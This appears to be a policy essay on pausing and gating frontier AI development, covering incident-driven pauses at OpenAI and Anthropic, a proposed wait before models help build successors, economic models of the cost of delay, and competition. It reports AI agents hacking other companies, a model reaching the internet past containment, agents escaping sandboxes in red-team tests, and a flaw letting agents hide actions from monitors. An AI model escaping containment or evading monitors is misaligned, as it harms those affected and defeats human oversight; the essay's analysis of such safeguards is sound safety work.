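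| OpenAI's September pause | A model's unauthorised internet access on 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Safety and security work | Escape tests, repairs, better shutdown controls | 11 days, until 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Poor results on staying within its permissions and reporting its work | Release of the model | Development of a successor | None; OpenAI replaced the model | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
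| Anthropic's next model, November to January | No incident; a wish for a higher standard | The start of pretraining | Small-scale research, product launches | Anthropic is satisfied with security and alignment | At least six weeks |

None of these stops covered everything a company was doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued in August. The September pause was broader. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to a post by Amodei cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

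After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took longer to restart research jobs than to stop them. It immediately cut off jobs on its leading models that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, but others needed more changes, and a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting on 18 August. A rule that requires a pause therefore has to name the jobs it covers, or a company could truthfully announce a pause while most of its work continued.

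### Stops after incidents and stops set in advance

Four of the seven stops came after a model had misbehaved. Only the restriction on Astra followed from a threshold OpenAI had published beforehand, the Critical level in its framework. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the restriction might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cybersecurity concerns.

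Even this case is not a clear test of staged development. OpenAI slowed down 17 days after revealing that its agents had hacked other companies, and it later cited both the attack and the possible Critical rating as reasons. Nobody can tell whether the threshold would have been enough without the attack.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial example of a release gate, because OpenAI held the model back after poor test results. The company released a successor nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But it had not published the minimum test result required for release, so outsiders couldn't tell how far short GPT-6.1 Astra fell or whether the successor met the same standard.

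The stops after incidents show that pausing is feasible. OpenAI stopped important training twice in about two months and still released two flagship models that autumn. This is evidence against the claim that competition makes even a pause of a week or two impossible. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for months, or before anything had gone wrong.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar criticism in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). He called the changes of pace a good first step, but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all leading developers instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventative controls were still missing.

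Anthropic's conduct in August shows why predictability matters. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued, citing a 186-page risk report, that its own safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after its July incidents. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic paused certain environments and not its most capable models as a whole. But anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have got the wrong impression. Developers could avoid this by announcing a stop when it begins.

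### A delay with no incident

Anthropic decided to delay its next model so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The decision did not follow an incident or a published threshold. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

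In one respect this is the most promising stop of the year, because it comes before training, the safest stage for a gate. But Anthropic has not said what standard its security or alignment must meet in January. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June the company argued a meaningful pause would need agreement between several well-resourced laboratories, rules for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it. Anthropic can't supply that agreement alone, but it could publish the conditions for ending its own delay and ask its embedded evaluators to confirm that it had met them.

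Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened, since no outsider saw the original November date. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, gives some independent reason to believe it. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing can't show whether Anthropic will wait longer if the security work is unfinished in January.

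A six-week delay also need not make the model six weeks less advanced. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued during the delay. If better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, six weeks of research would make the same computers about 13% more effective when training began. The delayed model could therefore be slightly better than the one Anthropic would have started training in November. It would still arrive later, and the company would have had the extra time to secure it.

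### Did safety improve during the stops?

The best evidence would come from running the same tests on the same model before and after a pause. OpenAI came closest to this with its long-running model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since staff regained access.

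That is a real improvement, but OpenAI gave no catch rate. It had also built the safeguards in response to the failures it replayed, so a new type of failure might still get through. The replays were inexact too, because the model doesn't always repeat the same action and OpenAI couldn't perfectly recreate each situation.

No such comparison exists for the August pause. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with planted temptations, and OpenAI says that when an automated reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, the model never tried to get around the decision. But Astra is a different model, and OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning can't explain much of it. The August work on containment also didn't prevent another model from reaching the internet from a research environment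 on 20 September.

OpenAI's monitors flagged that model within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The run then continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic stop that staff expected did not happen. Detection worked well, but stopping the run took far too long for a model that could do serious damage in an hour. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access.

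During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, using code and hints from its researchers. The agents escaped through flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

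Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

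Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra didn't lead to a clearly safer successor. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, though harder to monitor in some tests. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it would refuse. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be too harsh, since a more capable model that misbehaves at the same rate is no worse on that measure, though each failure could now do more harm.

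The effect of Anthropic's repairs is also hard to measure. Anthropic built a system that monitors a model's actions during training and blocks apparent attempts to escape. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it modified the system so that training wouldn't encourage models to evade it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments had to wait for a manual review and others for a better version of the system. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also ended its pause on outside cybersecurity tests and introduced new rules for the testers.

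In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic found that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behaviours it had missed, but says that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still hard. By the end of November it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI, but that count doesn't measure how serious the problems were or how many remain.

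A developer could produce much better evidence with little extra effort. When a pause began, it could save a copy of the model and run a fixed set of escape and sabotage tests, with outsiders choosing some of them in secret. It would run the same tests again before resuming and publish both sets of results.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next one

Amodei also proposes a different kind of delay, between training a new model and using it to build a successor. He accepts that AI can help people with this research, but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would need no people.

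Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Once the company has checked that the model is safe to use internally, staff may use it for safety and security research. This gives people time to study the model before it speeds up work on the next one. La Nación likens the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from accelerating.

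Amodei proposes legislation with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would again be exempt. He concedes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter, and he calls the company's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

Exempting safety researchers from a waiting period is sensible in principle. The wait is meant to give safety work time to catch up, and limiting the researchers to an older model would partly defeat that purpose. They also need access to the new model so they can test it.

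### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose the next model needs W days of work at the old speed, and the new model makes research s times faster. During a wait of w days, the company completes w days' worth of work at the old speed. The rest takes (W − w)/s days, so the whole cycle lasts

w + (W − w)/s = W/s + w(1 − 1/s).

If the next model needs 120 days of work at the old speed, the cycle lasts:

| Wait | New model doubles research speed (s = 2) | New model makes research ten times faster (s = 10) |
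|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

The wait lengthens the cycle most when AI greatly speeds up research. Anthropic's 14-day wait makes the cycle about 12% longer if the new model doubles research speed, and roughly twice as long if research becomes ten times faster. At that speed, a 60-day wait makes the cycle more than five times as long. If a new model made research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait would add about five days to a 109-day cycle. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should therefore expect the rule to slow progress very little.

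The exemption makes the wait more useful than it appears from these figures. If the new model also made safety work ten times faster, safety researchers could do up to 600 days of work at the old speed during a 60-day wait, while capability researchers would do 60 days of work. Some safety work can't be sped up that much, such as watching how a model behaves over several weeks of ordinary use.

The formula assumes that the wait is no longer than W, that the new model speeds up every part of the work equally, and that nobody uses it early. The second assumption is probably wrong, because a better research assistant can't shorten the training run much. Suppose the run takes 60 of the 120 days and the new model makes only the other 60 days' work ten times faster. The cycle would last 66 days with no wait and about 79 with a 14-day wait, an increase of 19%.

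### Ways around the rule

The safety exemption is also the easiest way to evade the waiting period. OpenAI found that its long-running model tended to forget instructions during long tasks. Training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer, but remembering instructions also makes a model more useful. A company could honestly describe the same experiment as either safety or capability research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

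Small internal experiments could undo much of the delay. Suppose a company quietly used the new model for a quarter of its capability research during a 60-day wait, and the older model for the rest. If the new model worked ten times as fast, average speed would be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.25 times the old speed. Work that would take 120 days with the older model would be finished in 37 days, before the wait ended, compared with 66 days if the company obeyed the rule. If the new model only doubled research speed, the same cheating would shorten the cycle from 90 days to about 83. The rule therefore needs the strictest enforcement when a new model speeds up research the most, which is also when the rule would do the most good.

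A company could also get around the wait in subtler ways. It could use a nearly finished version of the model before training officially ended, or have the new model generate data to teach an older one. It could also make several modest upgrades, none of which counted as "much more capable". Legislators would have to define that phrase, and should probably compare each model with the last one to complete a full wait, so that small upgrades are counted together. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check which staff had used the new model and for what, but would still have to judge whether an experiment was really about safety.

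### Is a strong feedback loop already under way?

How much the wait matters depends on how much each new model speeds up research. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. This is the best available evidence of a feedback loop, but Anthropic produced several models in that year, so each probably contributed less than a doubling. If three models contributed equally, each would have made research about 26% faster, and a 60-day wait would lengthen a 95-day cycle to about 108 days. Present evidence is therefore closer to the table's left-hand column than to its right, and the effect may be milder than either column shows.

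Some results suggest the effect could soon grow. Fist and Khan describe an Anthropic experiment in which models now do significantly better than people at speeding up the training of another model, given the same limited time. In a more open-ended project on an unsolved problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time (five to seven days). The second result is more striking because the models had to propose their own hypotheses, but it comes from a single project with only two people for comparison.

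OpenAI's long-running model also provided a small example of AI building on AI. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it found a better way to reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment a model makes during training). Several later record-breaking entries used the idea. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also found it and built on it in its own entry. The contest is tiny compared with training a leading model, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

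OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, which works under human direction and can do well-defined research that would take a skilled person several days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

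Fist and Khan list several reasons why automation might not speed up progress much. Experiments need computing power, which better ideas don't create. Each new improvement may be harder to find than the last, and training data may run short. Models may also keep improving at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, without becoming much better at the vaguer parts of research. As of August, an independent index had shown no recent acceleration.

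A speed-up compounds only if each model increases research speed by a larger factor than the work needed for the next improvement grows. If each model doubled research speed and each improvement took 1.5 times as much work as the one before, a 120-day cycle would be followed by cycles of 90, 68 and 51 days. If each improvement took 2.5 times as much work, the next two cycles would instead last 150 and 188 days. METR's estimate doesn't show which case applies, because it covers a single year in which spending on research also rose. The evidence supports a substantial acceleration at one or two companies, but not yet a strong feedback loop.

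If a strong loop did develop, a fixed wait would slow it without stopping it, because every model that completed its wait could start helping with research. Suppose each new model doubles research speed and every step takes the same 120 days' worth of work at the original speed:

| Successive models | Cycle with no wait | Cycle with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 days | 90 days |
| Second | 30 days | 60 days |
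| Third | 15 days | 30 days |
| Fourth | 7.5 days | 30 days |

The wait increases the total time for four models from 113 days to 210, which helps anyone trying to keep up a great deal. But the company would finish the third model before the second had completed its wait, so researchers would have to study both at once. The power to extend the wait is therefore more important than whether it starts at 60 or 90 days. An agency could refuse to let a model help build its successor until researchers had shown that they understood the model well enough to monitor it. Somebody would then have to decide how much understanding is enough.

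## What delay costs

An agency that extends a waiting period also delays whatever good the next model would have done. If advanced AI is going to cure diseases and make people richer, some people who die during the wait would otherwise have lived.

### The case against waiting

The investor Marc Andreessen made a harsh version of this objection in a 2023 manifesto. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). He listed car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix (TechRadar).

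Fortune's writer asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI might end. Andreessen could fairly answer the first question by saying that, although few people want to slow medical AI itself, making further scaling depend on test results would delay general models, which medical researchers also use. The second question is harder for him to answer because he counts only the deaths that delay would cause.

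In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts the deaths that would occur during a delay as well as those that building superintelligence could cause. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. To those who warn that building it would kill everyone, he replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day.

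His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would either kill them all immediately or give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400 more years of life. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years to those 40, the limit would be 33%. These percentages are break-even points for average lifespan and don't imply that anyone has a duty to accept that much risk. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system.

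Supporters of pacing can accept that the benefits of AI are large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he accepts that not building it would deprive humanity of those benefits. He disagrees with Andreessen about whether an extra year or two would reduce the risk enough to justify the loss.

### A break-even calculation

Bostrom's daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Even if AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, which is a generous assumption for opponents of delay, a year's delay would save lives overall if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and for a six-week delay the threshold is about 0.09 percentage points.

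The exact threshold is a little lower, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk after waiting is p, waiting must reduce the risk by 0.76 × (1 − p) percentage points, or about 0.6 points when p is 20%.

People who worry about AI often estimate much larger risks. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and expects a year of safety work to remove a tenth of it, gains one percentage point from the year. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% can't justify a year on these assumptions, even if it removes the risk completely, but could justify six weeks if they removed more than about 17% of it. A ten-year delay loses about 7.5 points, so Lifland's very long halt only makes sense for people who put the risk well above 7.5%.

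The threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even for one year (percentage points) | Break-even for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths on arrival | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| AI eventually prevents half of deaths | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Benefits come eight years later, discounted at 3% a year | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Years of life count; each death prevented adds ten years | 0.19 | 0.02 |
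| Ten future people count for each person now alive | 0.07 | 0.01 |

**Slower benefits** reduce the cost of delay less than one might expect. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulators. But if every cure arrives eight years after the AI that discovers it, delaying the AI by a year still delays every cure by a year. The delay leads to the same number of deaths, but they happen later. That lowers the threshold if people give less weight to later deaths, or if other medical progress would have saved the patients by then. The share of deaths that AI can eventually prevent affects the threshold more, and nobody knows what that share is.

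Faster drug approval could also reduce the harm from delay. Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments, once those methods work. If that shortened the approval process by a year, it could make up for a year's delay in the AI itself, at least for new drugs. Someone who cares mainly about patients could therefore support both a gate on the strongest models and faster drug approval.

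**Counting years of life** instead of deaths can lower the threshold, because most people who die are old. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, each person it saved might live another ten years, while the average victim of a global catastrophe would lose about 40. The threshold would then fall from about 0.76 to about 0.19. If AI also reversed ageing, an 85-year-old could gain as many years as a child, and the threshold would return to about 0.76.

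Counting **future generations** lowers it much further, since extinction would also prevent them from being born, whereas a delay mostly wouldn't. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best for future generations if they lowered the risk of extinction.

Counting future people also makes other dangers more important, because advanced AI might help prevent them. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, including those from synthetic biology. If each year without advanced AI carried an extra 0.1% chance of extinction, the first threshold in the table would rise only from 0.76 to 0.86, but the last would more than double, from 0.07 to 0.17.

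*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two kinds of risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, which is a reason not to leave the decision to those who expect to benefit soonest.

An average also hides disagreements between groups. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while a healthy young person has less reason to hurry. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many welfare calculations do, the best date moves earlier. People also care about their grandchildren and parents, though Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

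### How long would Bostrom wait?

Bostrom's more detailed calculations allow for safety work that steadily reduces the risk. He calculates the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
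| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. An early launch is better if the work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished.

The formula for the best launch date is

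t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because people have an average of 40 years left. But his own count of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of only 0.76%. The two differ because few people die young, so the deaths among people now alive will mostly come decades from now. For a short delay, the lower rate is more accurate.

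The choice of death rate makes a large difference in some cases. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the first year's work cuts the risk by two points. With a 2.5% death rate, deaths during that year cancel out about as much, which is why the formula gives a wait of only eight months. With a 0.76% death rate, the best wait is about 11 years. It would be slightly shorter if the calculation allowed for people ageing during the wait. Using the lower death rate leaves Bostrom's general pattern intact but weakens his conclusion that delays should usually be modest.

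In another version, Bostrom assumes that safety research is moderately productive before AGI exists, becomes very productive for a few months once researchers have the real system to study, and then slows down again. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The recommended pauses are often 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes safety work slows. Anyone who expects the productive period to last five years would get a longer pause from the same method.

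His advice also assumes that developers can safely keep the finished system while they study it. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt this, since OpenAI's agents did their damage before release. If a system might escape while developers are studying it, building it sooner also brings that danger sooner, so a developer would want some of the delay to come before training.

Bostrom's results support conditional gates over fixed-length pauses. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after failures. In one of his scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. Testing can therefore reduce the harm from delay, because a developer with good evidence doesn't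 have to wait as long just to be careful.

Critics object to the moral premise more than to the arithmetic. One commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think concern for existing people alone is the right view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label is partly fair. Bostrom often favours speeding up development before AGI, but he also wants a pause when AGI arrives and says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

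### Acemoglu and Lensman: wait and learn

Economists have studied how fast society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, such as AI-aided cyberattacks or mass unemployment. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and a more capable technology will do more damage. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

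A sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that a disaster leaves it stuck with that technology multiplied by what it would then lose. Suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 110 with the new one, and there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it has about a 10% chance of striking in any year and would leave half of the sectors stuck. The yearly chance of getting stuck is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%.

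Assume also that the damage would be 1.5 times the new technology's output, that the old technology grows by 1% a year and the new one by 3%, and that people discount the future at 5%. A stuck sector would lose 100/0.04 = 2,500 in future output from the old technology and suffer 55/0.02 = 2,750 in net damage. One percent of the total is 52.5, far more than the immediate gain of 10, so the sector should wait. After about eight years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming has fallen to 10% and the new technology's lead in output has grown, so the sector should switch.

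If the new technology grows by 4.5% a year instead, the best wait rises to about 12 years. When damage grows along with capability, faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more to lose from a disaster and a short delay gives up only a small part of very large future gains. But at short horizons, faster growth can also bring adoption forward.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that it is best to adopt a new technology slowly at first, then speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they cause will adopt it too quickly. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, as a social media platform might if it profited from disinformation that harmed democracy. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct both problems. If such taxes aren't possible, a government could ban the technology in the sectors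 where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough.

These results depend on people learning about the danger just by waiting. The calculation also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, a condition that would be hard to meet if AI produced the explosive growth some people expect.

### Gans: adopt and learn

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harm only by using AI, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it. The model has two periods, and a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each.

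An example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 30% chance that it also causes damage of 3. The planner weights the second period at 90% of the first.

| Can people reverse adoption? | How do people learn of harm? | Best adoption in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | By using AI | 100% |
| No | By using AI | 59% |
| No | By waiting, with a 50% chance of discovering it | 0% |

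When people can reverse adoption, the planner should adopt AI everywhere, find out whether it is harmful, and withdraw it if so. Learning this is valuable enough to justify full adoption even if the chance of harm is as high as 49%, compared with 33% if the planner could learn nothing. When people can't reverse adoption, the planner should try AI in only part of the economy first. If waiting alone is likely to reveal the harm, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's version, the planner should hold off on adopting AI at all.

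The benefits and dangers are the same in every row, so Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about how people learn about the dangers. That is partly an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from one danger to another. Developers can test whether a model can break into a hardened browser without releasing it, but laboratory tests can't easily show how AI will affect schools or jobs.

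### Jones: growth against extinction

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) asks how long society should use AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, the answer depends crucially on how risk-averse people are and whether the satisfaction they get from consumption has an upper limit. Bostrom adds that the total risk people should tolerate rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality.

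Suppose, for example, that being alive at today's income gives a person 5 units of welfare, and death gives none. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a tenfold increase in income raises welfare to 7.3, and the person should accept a risk of death of up to 32% in exchange. If welfare instead levels off at 6, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 17%. But extra years of life add welfare that money can't, so a cure for ageing could justify a larger risk than any rise in income.

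People who expect AI mainly to make them richer therefore have a weaker case for hurrying than people who expect it to keep them alive. Jones's model also leaves out learning about the risk over time, so it can't show whether a period of testing would be useful. Acemoglu and Lensman include learning but not extinction, and they measure damage in lost output. Bostrom includes both, but counts only people alive today. None of these calculations settles how long to wait before training a stronger model, but together they show which beliefs lead people to different answers.

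### Learning from use

If Gans is right, a gate could make the world less safe by preventing people from discovering problems while they are still small. OpenAI has long made a similar case for "iterative deployment", releasing successive models so that society can adapt and report what goes wrong. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, cites harms that are hard to assess before real use, such as misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

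Much of this is true. Hundreds of millions of users try things that a few hundred evaluators don't think of. But Gans's strongest result requires that people can withdraw the technology, and he treats catastrophic risk as mostly a worry about AGI rather than about the AI he is studying. Learning from use is a poor way to find out whether a model can help somebody start a pandemic, because the first clear evidence might be a pandemic.

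In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans proposes small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. His proposal is compatible with staged development if the experiments start with few users and someone has the power to end them.

A staged scheme can restrict only the strongest models and let existing ones spread. Hospitals, schools and software companies would keep using the models they have, and everyone would learn from the results while developers tested the next model. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to absorb a new technology, much of the benefit in the next few years will come from models that already exist.

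This also reduces the harm from delay, but how much depends on whether later generations are delayed too. Suppose existing models could eventually prevent 5% of deaths and the next generation 8%. Delaying the next generation by a year would then lead to about 1.9 million more deaths, and the break-even would be only 0.02 percentage points. But if every later generation also arrived a year late, the break-even would rise towards the 0.76 points of the original calculation. The lower figure therefore applies only if developers later make up the delay.

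### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Chip production continues when a developer pauses. If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, they can train a much stronger model as soon as it ends. Researchers call this unused capacity a compute overhang, or hardware overhang. McAleese and Bostrom warn that an overhang could make AI more dangerous. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

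Suppose that each year the computing power available for training doubles and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. The first training run after a one-year pause could then use six times as much effective compute as the last run before the pause. After a two-year pause it could use 36 times as much, but after six weeks the increase would be only about 23%. Anthropic's first safety policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. After a pause of about nine months, developers could pass that threshold in a single run.

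Short delays therefore create little overhang, but a pause of a year or more needs a plan for resuming. The simplest remedy is to limit the size of the first run afterwards. After a two-year pause, a developer could increase effective compute at most fourfold, test the result, and repeat this until it had used all its capacity. A 36-fold increase would take three such steps. This preserves the warning that intermediate models provide, although a developer with idle chips would want to rush through the steps.

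Restricting only the strongest models helps here too, because companies can use their chips to serve customers and run safety experiments. But they could move many of those chips to training once the restriction ended. A long restriction might also make investors less willing to pay for new chips, which would slow the build-up. The size of this effect is hard to know, and it would disappear if investors expected the restriction to end soon.

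Better methods are harder to control than chips, because researchers can develop many of them on small models that no gate covers. Bostrom's most extreme case is a pause that lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, at which point no authority could control them. This is a serious objection to a halt of several decades but a much weaker one to a halt of several months.

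Critics who warn about both lost lives and overhang also face a tension between the two arguments. The faster progress returns to where it would have been without a pause, the less patients lose from the delay, but the larger the dangerous jump. The same pause can't cause both harms in full, though it could cause some of each, for example if capabilities recovered quickly but drug trials did not. Limiting the size of each step after a pause is a deliberate choice to accept a longer delay in return for a smaller jump.

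## Competition, law and who decides

The calculations about delay assume that everyone waits. If one developer stops at a gate and its rivals carry on, the dangers of AI arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise, and the developer that stopped loses customers. A staged scheme therefore needs a way to hold several competitors at the same gate.

### Why each company gains by going ahead

Suppose two equally matched companies, A and B, reach a gate without the safeguards it requires. While they stay level, each has a position worth 10. A company that proceeds alone takes 4 from its rival. Each company that proceeds also creates a risk of a serious accident, which costs both companies 3 on average through damage, lost trust and hurried new laws. These numbers are invented. A's result comes first in each pair:

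| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| **A proceeds** | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

Both companies prefer the outcome where both hold (10 each) to the one where both proceed (4 each). But if B holds, A gets 11 by proceeding and 10 by holding. If B proceeds, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding. A does better by proceeding whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both proceed and get 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

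The dilemma disappears if each company expects to lose enough from its own recklessness. If each expected to lose 5 instead of 3, it would hold even if its rival didn't. Liability law can raise the expected loss by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Amodei wants any new law to leave liability intact, and Mowshowitz agrees, though neither thinks liability is enough alone. One reason is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

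A good reputation can also add to the value of holding. In the example, a reputation worth more than 1 would make holding the better choice. Amodei says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates mention safety mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

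### Verification, a lead or a legal duty

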